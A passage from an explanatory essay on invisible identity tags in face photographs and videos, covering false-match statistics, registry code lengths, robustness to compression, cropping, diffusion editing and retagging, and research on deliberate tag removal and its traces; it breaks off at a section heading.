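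Finally, Ben can leave the picture unaltered and lie about what it shows. He might post an old photograph of Ana at a peaceful march and claim it shows her at yesterday's riot. Her identity, landmarks and phases would all match. Lee and colleagues warn that a match with a published version "does not establish the truth of the depicted event". An identifier would be more useful than a description of the face, because it could lead readers to the original publication, with its date and caption.

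## How many bits it takes to name a source, and how often a match is chance

An identifier can lead readers to the right publication only if the match isn't due to chance. Suppose Ben uploads an untagged photograph of himself. FakeTagger's decoder still returns 30 bits, and if those bits match Ana's account number, the platform will raise a false alarm. Attackers can also cause false matches on purpose, but chance alone causes enough to affect how long a tag must be.

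### Testing whether there is a tag at all

Before looking up an identifier, the software needs a presence test, which decides whether the picture has a tag. One approach is to give the decoder a separate output for this test. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Google has used to tag more than ten billion images and video frames. The system's decoder produces a detection score as well as the message bits, so the software can detect a tag without interpreting the message.

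Many other decoders return only message bits. A publisher who wants to know whether a picture comes from one particular portrait can count how many of the n bits agree with that portrait's code, and accept the match if at least k do. If an untagged picture produces random bits, the chance of a false match is

P(k, n) = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, set k so that this chance is at most one in a million. For a 100-bit tag, k is 74.

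A riskier approach is to accept any bits that an error-correcting code can turn into a valid message. The detector in TrustMark, Adobe's open-source tagging system, takes this approach. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran its four versions on 85 untagged images and three processed copies of each. For 6 to 15 percent of the images, depending on the version, the detector reported a tag in at least one copy. Error correction accepts nearly valid strings, and a random string is nearly valid fairly often. When the researchers required 74 of the 100 bits to match an expected code, the same readings produced no false matches.

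### The chance of matching a stranger

An investigator who finds a suspect picture usually has to check it against the whole registry, and each registered code gives an untagged picture another chance to match by accident. The chance of matching one k-bit code exactly is 1/2ᵏ, so with N sources the chance of matching any of them is about N/2ᵏ, as long as the result is small.

With 100 million accounts and FakeTagger's 30 bits, the chance that an untagged picture matches some account's number is 100,000,000 / 1,073,741,824, or about 9 percent. Wang and colleagues considered 30 or 35 bits enough because either length can give every user a different number, but that doesn't prevent chance matches. With 35 bits, the chance would be 0.3 percent, which is still about 3 million of every billion untagged pictures. Getting below one in a million takes 47 bits.

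These figures require every bit to match. A tag that has been through a face swap will often have errors, and tolerating them makes false matches more likely. For each 64-bit code, there are 679,121 strings that differ from it in at most four places. With 100 million sources, the chance of a false match is then

100,000,000 × 679,121 / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 3.7 in a million.

A 30-bit tag is too short to allow for errors. If the accounts had random codes, tolerating a single wrong bit would make about 94 percent of untagged pictures match at least one account.

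The table shows how many bits must match to keep the chance of a false match at or below one in a million. Most of the figures for one known source come from Kazempourradi and colleagues, and the figures for 100 million sources follow from the same formula.

| Bits in the tag | Matches needed, one known source | Matches needed, any of 100 million sources |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Not possible | Not possible |
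| 32 | 30 | Not possible |
| 48 | 41 | 48 |
| 64 | 51 | 61 |
| 100 | 74 | 87 |
| 256 | 167 | 189 |
| 1,024 | 589 | 635 |

Long tags can tolerate a much larger share of wrong bits. By the same calculation, a 128-bit tag such as SepMark's could have 21 wrong bits and still be usable in a search of 100 million sources. Its robust decoder got about ten bits wrong after SimSwap, the hardest tool in its tests, so a search could work in most cases.

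FakeTagger's spare bits could also help rule out chance matches. The encoder hides 150 bits to protect a 30-bit number, so the software could convert the recovered number back into 150 bits and compare them with the bits the decoder read. If the 150-bit codes were random and the software accepted up to 30 differences, an untagged picture would have about a three in a million chance of matching any of 100 million accounts. FakeTagger's learned codes may be less evenly spread than random ones, so someone would have to measure the false match rate on untagged pictures.

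### Pictures that share an identifier

LIDMark's 16-bit identifier has 65,536 possible values, which Wu and colleagues call sufficient for most scenarios. But once all the values are in use, any identifier read from an untagged picture will match a source.

Duplicates appear much sooner. Wu and colleagues compute each identifier by applying SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, to the picture's file name and keeping 16 bits of the result. They say this guarantees uniqueness. The full 256-bit result is unique for practical purposes, but 16 bits of it are not. Among 300 pictures there are 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 65,536 chance of sharing an identifier. The chance of at least one duplicate is

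1 − e^(−44,850/65,536) ≈ 50 percent.

If the 30,000 pictures in CelebA-HQ were given random 16-bit identifiers, about 37 percent would share an identifier with at least one other picture. With 32-bit identifiers, the chance of at least one duplicate would reach 50 percent at about 77,000 pictures. A registry could avoid duplicates by issuing numbers in order, but it would run out of 16-bit numbers after 65,536 pictures.

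### From wrong bits to wrong names

An identifier must also be readable after the image is edited. On CelebA-HQ portraits 256 pixels wide, the 16-bit version of LIDMark had its highest bit error rate, 8.47 percent, after editing with StarGAN-v2. If errors are independent, the chance that all 16 bits are right is about 24 percent (0.9153¹⁶). The 32-bit version had 14.33 percent of its bits wrong after the same edit, which under the same assumption would leave fewer than 1 percent of identifiers intact. The longer identifier reduces duplicates but is almost useless after this edit unless the search tolerates errors.

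The true figures may be better, since errors often cluster in a few pictures. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested PixelSeal, a 256-bit tag for images of any kind, and found that at one strength setting its decoder read 98.8 percent of bits correctly after JPEG compression. If the errors had been independent, about 5 percent of messages would have survived intact, but 32 percent did. Every picture had at least 167 matching bits, so a publisher who knew the code could have confirmed the tag in every one.

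Someone who does not know the code can search for the registered code closest to the reading, but this could identify the wrong person if two codes are similar. In *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) therefore choose each new user's code to differ as much as possible from the existing ones. With 100,000 users and 64-bit codes, the two most similar codes differed in about 14 places. Their search tolerates up to six wrong bits. A reading within six bits of Ana's code must differ from every other user's code in at least eight, so Ana's code is the closest match.

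Requiring more bits to match makes a wrong identification less likely but leaves more pictures unidentified. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) modified an image generator so that each user's copy adds a different 48-bit tag to every picture it produces. To keep false matches below one in a million, they required 41 matching bits with one user and 44 with 1,000 users. With 100,000 users, they estimated that comparing tags would identify the right user for 98 percent of unaltered pictures, but for only 40 percent of pictures that had been cropped, brightened and compressed. They found no pictures matched to the wrong user.

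### A billion pictures and 2,000 fakes

Gowal and colleagues expect platforms and search engines to run tag decoders on most content people share on the web. At that scale, even a tiny error rate causes many false matches.

Suppose a platform scans a billion pictures, including 2,000 fakes made from tagged portraits. The decoder can read the tag in 90 percent of those fakes, and one untagged picture in a million matches a registered source by chance. The scan would find 1,800 of the fakes and produce about 1,000 false matches. Even with such a low rate of chance matches, more than a third of the 2,800 matches would be wrong.

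The next table keeps everything else the same and changes the false match rate.

| False match rate per picture | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,000,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,800 | 100,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in a million | 1,800 | 1,000 | 64% |
| 1 in a billion | 1,800 | 1 | 99.9% |

In practice, a lower false match rate usually requires a stricter threshold, so the number of true matches would fall as well.

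Passive detectors have the same problem on a larger scale. Fernandez and colleagues cite a detector that caught half of AI-generated images but wrongly flagged about 1 in 100 genuine ones. On a platform that receives a billion images a day, it would wrongly flag about 10 million of them.

The example leaves out unaltered copies of tagged portraits, which would also match and might outnumber the fakes many times over.

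A false match is easy to dismiss if the registry entry leads to a particular picture. Ana's portrait and a stranger's holiday photo will look nothing alike, whereas a face swap usually keeps the pose and much of the background. If the tag contains only Ana's account number, the platform would have to compare the suspect picture with every picture she has uploaded.

### Why untagged pictures don't produce random bits

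All of these calculations treat the bits from an untagged picture as fair coin tosses. But Fernandez and colleagues found that one of their decoder's 48 bits came out as 1 on about 95 percent of untagged pictures, and that some bits tended to vary together. They added a correction called whitening, which shifts and recombines the decoder's outputs to remove most of these patterns. The most lopsided bit then came out as 1 in 68 percent of pictures, compared with 52 percent in a simulation of fair coin tosses.

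This was close enough for the formula to work. When Fernandez and colleagues compared 1.4 million untagged photographs with ten random codes, the false match rate agreed closely with the prediction down to about one in a million, and was slightly lower than predicted below that. *LaWa* (2024), which describes another 48-bit tag for generated images, also reports fewer false matches than predicted at strict thresholds. But *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) compared the predicted and measured rates for WavMark, an audio tag, and concluded that the theoretical guarantee "is not valid in practice".

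Choosing the codes at random solves part of the problem. *VideoMarkBench* (2025) points out that each bit of a random code has a 50 percent chance of matching the bit decoded from an untagged picture. This is true however biased the decoder is, so the formula gives the right average over all the codes a registry might have issued.

The average false-match rate can hide a very bad result for one person. Suppose a decoder returns the same 30 bits for every untagged picture. If 100 million people have random codes, there is a 9 percent chance that at least one of them has that code. Every untagged picture on the platform would then falsely match that person, while there would be no false matches if nobody had the code. Real decoders are less extreme, but some users will still have codes that untagged pictures match unusually often. A registry could test each new code on a large set of untagged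 pictures and reject the codes that match most often.

Account numbers issued in order carry a greater risk of chance matches than random codes, because the first 100 million all begin with three zeros when written in 30 bits. If a decoder returned zeros in those positions for every untagged picture, and random bits elsewhere, the share matching an account would rise from 9 to about 75 percent.

Even a slight bias in the bits can matter in a large registry. Jiang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the false match rate when each bit has a somewhat better than even chance of matching. They also estimate that, with 100 million users and a chance as high as 0.55, their system would still detect and attribute nearly all tagged pictures. With their usual 64-bit codes and six permitted errors, the upper limit on false matches under the same assumption is about 6 percent, compared with 0.05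 percent for fair coin tosses. This limit is pessimistic because it assumes that every bit is more likely than not to match the registered codes, and the rate measured in their smaller experiments was well below the limit.

### Measuring the false match rate

Developers can avoid the coin-toss assumption by testing the decoder on many untagged pictures. If n independent pictures produce no false matches, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.7/n, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that it would take 3,688 pictures without a false match to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. With their own 85 images, they could show only that it was below 4.2 percent. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3.7 million pictures.

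Processed copies of the same picture don't count as extra pictures, because they tend to give the same result. Results also depend on the mix of pictures tested. TrustMark's detector reported tags in up to three of eight high-dynamic-range images, well above its overall rate, although eight is too few for a precise estimate. A platform for portraits should therefore test untagged portraits, including screenshots, filtered selfies and fakes.

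Gowal and colleagues set their threshold using a separate collection of n untagged pictures. For a suspect picture x, they calculate

p(x) = (1 + number of untagged pictures that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1).

If the software reports a tag only when p is at most 0.001, the false positive rate should be no more than 0.1 percent, provided the collection resembles the pictures people submit. With n untagged pictures in the collection, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a threshold of one in a million needs at least 999,999 of them. Gowal and colleagues calculate a similar value from tagged pictures and let the software give no answer when the evidence is unclear.

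The SynthID paper argues for a single detection threshold because a platform has to choose one without knowing how each picture was processed. It compares SynthID-O, the version of SynthID for outside partners, with other systems by setting each system's threshold so that false positives averaged 0.1 percent across severe versions of 30 kinds of processing. At that setting, SynthID-O detected 99.98 percent of tagged images across processing of varying strength. The paper considers AUC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds, too insensitive for this purpose because it mostly reflects thresholds that would cause far too many false alarms.

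The 0.1 percent rate is useful for comparing systems, but it would mean a million false positives in a billion untagged pictures. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* gives a stricter rate, one in 10,000, as an example of an acceptable one, and *VideoMarkBench* uses the same figure.

Fernandez and colleagues and Kazempourradi and colleagues both give a false match rate of one in a million, but the first rate covers a search of all their users' codes and the second covers a comparison with one code. Searching a registry of a million codes at the second rate would produce about one false match for every untagged picture. A published false match rate therefore means little without the size of the registry, the number of wrong bits allowed, and the share of tagged fakes that the decoder can still read at that threshold.

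## What compression, resizing, editing and a second tag do to the first

How many tagged pictures a decoder can still read depends on how people and platforms have altered them since tagging. A platform may shrink and compress Ana's portrait, a friend may crop it or apply a filter, and Ben may redraw part of it with an image editor. Each change damages the tag differently, so a tag that easily survives one can be unreadable after another.

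### Compression and resizing

JPEG compression divides a picture into squares of 8 by 8 pixels. It represents each square as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard, and stores the strength of each pattern as a rounded number. The rounding is usually coarser for fine patterns, because people are less likely to notice errors in them.

Suppose JPEG rounds the strength of one pattern to the nearest multiple of 20, and the original strength was 100. If the encoder raised it to 107, JPEG rounds it back to 100 and the change disappears. If the encoder raised it to 112, JPEG rounds it up to 120, and the change grows from 12 to 20. So a tag can survive if its changes are large, or if it repeats small changes in many squares, since some of them will cross a rounding boundary.

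Making the tag stronger helps but lowers picture quality. With the tag at low strength, Kazempourradi and colleagues recovered 32 percent of PixelSeal messages whole after JPEG compression. They recovered 76 percent at the default strength and 87 percent at twice the default, while picture quality, measured by PSNR, fell from 48 to 46 and then 40 decibels. Error correction was more effective. TrustMark includes spare bits for correcting errors, and three of its four versions returned every message whole at the default strength.

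Tags are harder to read in small pictures. ChunkySeal, the 1,024-bit system, read 93 percent of its bits across the whole test but only 79 percent in a set of 768-by-512-pixel photographs, and many face pictures online are smaller than that.

Shrinking a picture merges neighbouring pixels, which removes any detail finer than the new pixels, and enlarging it again doesn't bring the detail back. Test results on resizing vary widely. *Video Seal* (2024), which introduced a tag for video, compared six systems, and all of them still read at least 99 percent of their bits correctly after the frames were shrunk to nearly half size. Two of the six did much worse on small portraits in the tests that Wu and colleagues ran for LIDMark, where MBRS misread 11 to 14 percent of its bits after resizing and CIN 25 to 35 percent. A small portrait probably has less detail to lose, although the two studies may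 also have resized the pictures differently.

### Cropping, screenshots and filters

Cropping leaves the remaining pixels unchanged but moves them relative to the edges of the picture. A decoder that reads a bit from the top left corner will then read the wrong part of the picture. When Kazempourradi and colleagues kept only the middle half of each picture's width and height, TrustMark and Video Seal did no better than guessing. PixelSeal still read 83 percent of its bits correctly, and WAM, which estimates pixel by pixel where a picture has a tag, read 96 percent. But WAM's message has only 32 bits, too few to search a registry of 100 million sources.

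None of the six systems in the *Video Seal* comparison could read the tag in a frame rotated 90 degrees. MBRS and CIN also failed on mirror images, which matters because some phones save selfies mirrored. Software can handle both problems by trying all four rotations of the picture and of its mirror image. This gives an untagged picture eight chances of a false match instead of one, so the threshold for a match has to be stricter. Undoing a crop is harder because the software has to guess how much is missing on each side.

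A screenshot can combine resizing, cropping and a new round of compression. *ScreenMark* reports correctly reading more than 94 percent of the bits in a 100-bit tag after capture with each of four real screenshot tools. If errors were independent, 94 percent accuracy would leave only about one tag in 500 intact. But a search among 100 million sources needs only 87 matching bits, so the tag would still be useful.

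One of those four tools came from WeChat, but a screenshot taken with it doesn't show what happens to a picture sent through WeChat. Few studies seem to upload tagged portraits to a real social platform and download them again. Most apply one kind of processing at a time, whereas a platform may crop, shrink and compress the same file. *Pixel Seal* (2025) combines cropping, JPEG compression and a change in brightness in one test. Only two systems, PixelSeal and InvisMark, still read more than 90 percent of their bits.

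Filters that brighten a picture mostly scale the tag with the rest of the image, so its pattern remains unless many pixels reach pure white. Colour changes can do more damage. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *High-Fidelity Face Content Recovery via Tamper-Resilient Versatile Watermarking*, tested eight existing systems and their own, VeriFi, on portraits. Among the existing systems, WAM read every bit after JPEG compression but only 60 percent after random colour changes, while StableGuard read 60 percent after JPEG and 99.9 percent after the colour changes. WAM's tag consists of strongly coloured patterns, which may be why colour changes affect it so much.

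### Eight systems and five face manipulators

The LIDMark study by Wu and colleagues has one of the broadest comparisons of tags on faces. It includes two systems not yet described here: EditGuard, which hides a second signal to show where someone edited a picture, and KAD-Net, which, like SepMark, has two decoders. The table gives the percentage of bits that each system misread in portraits 128 and 256 pixels wide. "Ordinary" is the average for untouched, resized, blurred and compressed portraits, and "face changes" is the average for five manipulation tools, including UniFace.

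| System | Ordinary, 128 | Ordinary, 256 | Face changes, 128 | Face changes, 256 | UniFace only, 128 | UniFace only, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBRS | 2.88 | 6.09 | 11.34 | 20.48 | 0.48 | 26.57 |
| CIN | 6.94 | 8.58 | 26.71 | 31.34 | 11.80 | 48.27 |
| SepMark | 4.34 | 0.92 | 6.04 | 11.34 | 0.34 | 31.93 |
| EditGuard | 1.08 | 2.50 | 16.80 | 22.56 | 9.17 | 49.41 |
| LampMark | 3.08 | 3.05 | 7.53 | 10.21 | 6.28 | 29.85 |
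| DiffMark | 0.46 | 0.68 | 3.52 | 2.98 | 0.01 | 2.20 |
| KAD-Net | 0.62 | 0.55 | 6.47 | 3.08 | 7.24 | 2.31 |
| LIDMark | 0.27 | 0.10 | 3.33 | 2.55 | 0.01 | 2.44 |

LIDMark has the lowest average error rates, but Wu and colleagues were testing their own system and had trained it on four of the five manipulators. They do not say whether they retrained the other seven systems on the same manipulators. LIDMark's error rate also covers only its 16-bit identifier, while the other systems had to recover 30 bits at the smaller size and 128 at the larger one.

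Error rates depend on more than whether a system was trained on the tool. LIDMark misread less than 1 percent of its bits after InfoSwap, the tool left out of its training. It did worst after StarGAN-v2, which was in its training. At 128 pixels, it misread 16 percent of its bits, more than any other system except CIN. Wu and colleagues point out that StarGAN-v2 alters the background as well as the face, so less of the tagged picture remains.

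SepMark's results show how much a single test can mislead. After a UniFace swap, it misread 0.34 percent of its bits in the smaller portraits and 31.93 percent in the larger ones. The larger portraits carry a longer message, but crowding doesn't seem to explain the rise, because they also have four times as many pixels. The space for each bit hardly changed, from about 546 pixels to 512. After a SimSwap swap, the error rate was lower in the larger portraits, at 12 percent compared with 20 in the smaller ones. The rise after UniFace also appeared in a second collection of photographs, from 0.41 to 25.52 percent, so it probably isn't due to the choice of pictures. It is unclear why UniFace has this effect.

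An error rate of 32 percent means about 41 wrong bits out of 128, but a search of 100 million sources can tolerate only 21. Someone who had seen only the results for small portraits would expect nearly every search to succeed.

Results for the same system also differ between laboratories. After InfoSwap, EditGuard misread 6 percent of its bits in Wu and colleagues' test on larger portraits, but 51 percent in Yu and colleagues' test. *LampMark* (2024) reports that LampMark generally survives ordinary processing. Wu and colleagues found fewer than 2 percent wrong bits after JPEG compression, but Yu and colleagues found 16 percent. The studies used messages of different lengths and perhaps different settings, which could explain some of the gap. The LIDMark study may also contain a copying error. Four of LampMark's five error rates for the larger portraits are the same to two decimal places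 in both photo collections, which is very unlikely by chance.

### Video

Video compression rounds patterns much as JPEG does, and it also removes repetition between frames. A codec such as H.264 stores an occasional frame in full. For most other frames, it copies blocks from nearby frames, shifts them to follow any movement, and stores only the remaining difference, coarsely rounded. A faint tag changes that difference only slightly, and the rounding can erase the change. The copied blocks may still contain parts of the tag, but if Ana has turned her head, those parts have moved with her face and are no longer where the tag decoder expects them.

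*Pixel Seal* reports that video compression lowered the share of bits recovered for every system tested and was much harder to withstand than image compression. Kazempourradi and colleagues tagged six high-definition clips, each 2.5 seconds long, and compressed them at a common H.264 setting. At their default strength, PixelSeal and Video Seal each recovered more than 98 percent of their bits, but recovered the whole message from only four of the six clips. With tags twice as strong, PixelSeal recovered the whole message from five clips and Video Seal from all six.

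As with still pictures, a tag can be too strong. When Video Seal ran at more than five times its default strength, the software recovered none of the six messages, although the tag was far more visible. Kazempourradi and colleagues explain that the codec degrades strong patterns too, and that the decoder had not been trained on tags this strong. Six clips are too few to give precise recovery rates.

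These figures already combine every frame of a clip. For each bit, the decoder produces a number that is positive for a 1 and negative for a 0, and the software averages these numbers over all the frames before deciding. This helps less than it would if the frames' errors were independent. Neighbouring frames look alike, and the codec copies parts of one into the next, so they tend to have the same errors, which averaging can't correct. If the errors were independent and each frame had 20 percent of its bits wrong, a majority vote over 25 frames, or about a second of video, would get only about 0.04 percent wrong.

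A few unusual frames can also make averaging fail. Suppose nine frames give a value of 1 for some bit and a tenth gives −20. The average is −1.1, so the software reads a 0 although nine of the ten frames were right. The median is still 1. *VideoMarkBench* compares seven ways of combining frames and concludes that combining the decoder's raw numbers generally works best, and that medians are more robust than averages.

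Detection can also fail if only part of a video has a tag. Suppose Ben puts ten seconds of Ana's tagged video into a 100-second compilation. A tenth of the frames match her code perfectly and the rest match about half its bits by chance, so the average match is 55 percent. That is well below the 70 percent or so that *VideoMarkBench* requires for a 96-bit tag.

Software could instead check each frame separately and count how many pass. This would find Ana's ten seconds, but an untagged video would also have many more chances of a false match. At a false match rate of nearly one in 10,000 per frame, a ten-minute video with 15,000 frames would have about one false match on average. Neighbouring frames would often pass together, so even a short run of matching frames could be due to chance.

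The result can even depend on the computer. Kazempourradi and colleagues decoded the same compressed files on two types of processor and got some different bits, because the two machines converted the video's colours slightly differently. This would rarely matter for a clear match, but it could lead two experts to disagree about a borderline one.

These were ordinary videos, not face swaps. The developers of LIDMark and VeriFi tested still pictures and leave video for future work.

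### Editing with diffusion models

Editing a tagged portrait with a diffusion model may harm the tag much more than compression does, because the model generates a new picture that resembles the original, whereas compression degrades the existing one.

Suppose Ben gives such an editor Ana's portrait and asks it to make her look ill. Many editors first mix the portrait with random noise:

noisy picture = √ᾱ × portrait + √(1 − ᾱ) × noise

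As in DiffMark, ᾱ is smaller when there is more noise. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a tag that changes them by four steps out of 255 has a size of about 0.03. With ᾱ at 0.5, the tag shrinks to about 0.02 and the noise has a typical size of 0.7, more than 30 times as large. A decoder might still find the tag in the noisy image by adding up evidence from thousands of pixels. But the editor then replaces the noise with plausible skin and hair, and it isn't trained to restore a faint pattern. Other editors start from pure noise and use the portrait only as a guide.

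*Editing Away the Evidence* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) and *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (Gu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) make mathematical arguments of this kind. Both papers describe their results tables as hypothetical, so neither is evidence of how often tags fail in practice.

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, which tests 11 existing systems and their own, VINE. They first added simple ring-shaped patterns to 1,000 pictures, edited each picture with and without its pattern, and compared the results. Editing mostly removed fine and medium-detail patterns but left coarse ones largely intact. Blurring had a similar effect, but JPEG compression did not, which suggests that whether a tag survives JPEG compression is a poor guide to whether it will survive editing.

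The next table shows how often a tag was still detectable, with the threshold set to allow false alarms in 0.1 percent of untagged pictures. Instruct-Pix2Pix and UltraEdit are diffusion editors that follow written instructions. The last column is for frames from videos that another model generated from a tagged still.

| System | Instruct-Pix2Pix, whole picture | UltraEdit, whole picture | UltraEdit, selected area | Still turned into video |
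|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepMark | 88% | 52% | 93% | 9% |
| MBRS | 84% | 8% | 100% | 14% |
| StegaStamp | 94% | 51% | 99% | 31% |
| TrustMark | 78% | 43% | 77% | 40% |
| EditGuard | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| VINE, most robust version | 97% | 87% | 100% | 36% |

The amount of the picture an editor redraws seems to matter more than which editor it is. Lu and colleagues detected nearly all the MBRS tags when UltraEdit changed only a selected area, but only 8 percent when it edited the whole picture. Turning a still into a video was the hardest case for most systems. The people and the camera may move, so the tag's pattern no longer lines up. The generator also weakened both coarse and fine patterns. An animated portrait of Ana would therefore probably be hard to trace through a tag in the original photograph.

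VINE did well partly because its developers trained it on blurred pictures, which pushed the tag into coarser detail. In a simple version of the system, adding blur to the training raised detection from 33 to 62 percent after UltraEdit had changed the whole picture. It also lowered PSNR from 38 to 36 decibels. The developers trained the most robust version on Instruct-Pix2Pix as well, so its result for that editor is less impressive than its result for UltraEdit. All the editors date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may affect tags differently.

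Tests by Yu and colleagues support the idea that the extent of redrawing matters. They used two diffusion tools that fill in a selected area of a portrait. SepMark read 98 to 99 percent of its bits after these edits, compared with 92 percent after face swaps with InfoSwap and 88 percent after swaps with E4S. TrustMark showed the same pattern, but WAM did worse after both diffusion tools than after either swap. It is therefore hard to judge a tag's chances of surviving a diffusion edit without knowing how much of the picture is new.

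### A second tag

Suppose Ben makes no edits but uploads Ana's tagged portrait to a platform that tags every picture. The platform's encoder was trained to hide a message in untagged photographs while changing them as little as possible. It cannot distinguish the existing tag from the portrait's own fine texture, so it may overwrite the tag.

*Uncovering and Mitigating Destructive Multi-Embedding Attacks in Deepfake Proactive Forensics* tests how a second tag affects the first in six systems. In the main test, the researchers tagged each portrait, tagged it again with the same system and a different random message, and tried to read the first message. The second tag raised the average bit error rate, the percentage of the first message's bits that the decoder misread, from 0.50 to 38.17 percent. The researchers then retrained each system to recover the first message after a second tagging.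 The table gives each decoder's bit error rate for the first message.

| System | One tag | Two tags | Two tags, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SepMark | 0.08 | 48.62 | 0.05 |
| LampMark | 0.50 | 6.42 | 0.12 |
| WaveGuard | 0.00 | 41.42 | 0.02 |
| EditGuard | 0.00 | 33.93 | 2.43 |
| MBRS | 0.66 | 49.10 | 1.52 |
| HiDDeN | 1.88 | 49.54 | 2.07 |

An error rate near 50 percent could mean that the decoder read nothing, or that it read the second message instead of the first. Two random messages agree on about half their bits, so a decoder that read the second message perfectly would still get about half of the first one wrong. In that case, Ana's portrait would still have a readable tag, but the tag would point to Ben, who uploaded it second. The study doesn't report how well the decoders read the second message, so its results don't show which happened.

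LampMark was the exception, which the researchers credit to its landmark-based tag. But the LampMark tag in their tests was also unusually strong, which would make it harder to overwrite whatever information it carried. Its PSNR was 27 decibels, equivalent to a typical change of about 11 steps in each colour value. Wu and colleagues measured 42.5 decibels for LampMark at the same picture size, or about two steps.

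A second tag from a different system often did much less harm. SepMark misread 1.2 percent of its bits after EditGuard added a tag, 2.5 percent after HiDDeN and 5.6 percent after LampMark. LampMark misread less than 4 percent after any of the three other systems tested. Different encoders probably hide their messages in different patterns, which can overlap without cancelling each other. But EditGuard misread 30 percent of its bits after HiDDeN, 38 percent after LampMark and 51 percent after SepMark. Repeated tagging also causes more errors, and SepMark misread 26 percent of its bits after five LampMark tags.

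Retraining brought the average error rate for two tags from the same system down to about 1 percent. It was less reliable when the tags came from different systems. EditGuard still misread 23 percent of its bits after SepMark added a tag, and LampMark's error rate after five SepMark tags fell only from 11 to 10 percent. The researchers say that retraining did not reduce picture quality, but in their own figures PSNR fell for three of the six systems. HiDDeN's fell from 25 to 22 decibels, which is low enough for the tag to be visible.

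The published error rates are for tagging alone, with no face swap or compression between the two tags. Retraining also changes the encoder, so a publisher would have to retag its pictures to benefit, and copies already in circulation would keep the old tag.

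## Deliberate removal and false tags

Compression or a second tag can accidentally destroy Ana's tag. Ben may also remove the tag on purpose, which leaves an investigator without a lead, or put her tag on a picture she never uploaded, which gives the investigator a wrong lead.

### Removing a tag

In theory, a determined adversary can erase any invisible tag. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (Goonatilake and Ateniese, 2026) summarises the best-known result of this kind, *Watermarks in the Sand*. That result assumes that the adversary can make small changes to a picture and judge whether the changed picture is still as good. After enough changes that preserve quality, the decoder will no longer detect the tag. Roughly, this is because a useful decoder must reject almost all untagged pictures, so only a tiny share of the pictures of similar quality count as tagged. A picture that has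 been changed enough will probably no longer be one of them.

The result doesn't show that removal takes few resources, or that the final picture still shows the same thing as the original. A different picture of equal quality may be enough for someone who wants any convincing photograph of a riot. But Ben's fake must still look like Ana's portrait with a new face or expression.

Some tags are much easier to remove than others. Ko and Kim (2026), in *PP-Mark*, had an image generator redraw tagged pictures, then looked for the tags with thresholds that allowed about 1 percent false alarms. They found 39 to 85 percent of TrustMark's tags, depending on how heavily the generator had redrawn the pictures, but at most 10 percent of the tags from HiDDeN, Stable Signature or InvisMark. They found 98 percent of the tags from their own system, PP-Mark. But PP-Mark hides its tag in the random noise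 from which a generator starts, so it cannot protect a photograph like Ana's.

Removing a tag usually lowers image quality to some degree. In one example from *MetaSeal* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2025), redrawing a tagged picture made the tag unreadable but lowered the PSNR from 35.6 to 23.2 decibels, which means the typical change in each colour value rose from about 4 steps to 18. SSIM fell from 0.965 to 0.909. Zhou and colleagues argue that such damage makes the picture less useful to an adversary. But this is only one picture, and a redrawn picture can still look sharp despite thousands of small differences from the original.

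### Traces of removal

An adversary who removes a tag usually wants the picture to pass as ordinary. Goonatilake and Ateniese therefore tested whether removal leaves traces. They trained a separate detector for each of six removal methods, aiming to flag no more than 1 percent of ordinary pictures by mistake. Each detector recognised at least 99 percent of the pictures altered by its method. In another test, covering five of the methods, only one of 750 pictures lost its tag, stayed close to the original and was missed by the trace detector.

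A picture that gets past one detector can still carry traces that another can find. Goonatilake and Ateniese altered the output of one removal method to fool a particular detector, and 99.97 percent of the pictures got past it. A newly trained detector then separated the same pictures from ordinary ones perfectly.

However, all these detectors were trained on examples of the removal methods they were meant to detect. A new method might leave traces that no existing detector can detect. Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that, under idealised assumptions, a remover could leave no trace.

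With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, trace detectors are better suited to examining a single disputed picture than to scanning a whole platform. A trace suggests only that someone processed the picture in a way that resembles tag removal. It doesn't show that the face was changed, and it can't be used to recover Ana's account number.

### Does the extra effort stop people?

The usual reply to these results is that tags don't have to stop everyone. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* says "Watermarking keeps honest people honest" and argues that removal should be difficult and deliberate, and that the law could make it a crime, as happened with copy protection. *CLUE-MARK* (2024) similarly argues that even if skilled users can remove tags from AI-generated pictures, the tags stop low-effort users from flooding social networks with unmarked images. Gowal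 and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible, and that they aimed to make the main attacks on SynthID as difficult and expensive as possible.

*On-Device Watermarking* (2025) takes the opposite view, that bypassing tags is already "very accessible" and will stay that way because people want realistic unmarked pictures.

Researchers do not seem to have published a count of how many people who misuse pictures try to remove the tags, and how many give up. Such a count would be direct evidence of deterrence. The existing support is indirect. Careless removal lowers image quality and leaves traces, but this doesn't show that either effect deters anyone.

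The argument also depends on who has to make the effort. Inventing a removal method takes skill, but using one in an app may take a single click. Suppose people make 1,000 fakes from tagged portraits, and a decoder can read 90 percent of the tags that nobody has tried to remove. If people remove the tags from 10 percent of the fakes, the decoder can still trace 810. If an easy app raises that share to 60 percent, the decoder can trace only 360.

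I find the effort argument most convincing for people who post in bulk or never think about tags. It is much weaker for someone like Ben, who has chosen a particular victim and needs only one picture.

### What a missing tag can show

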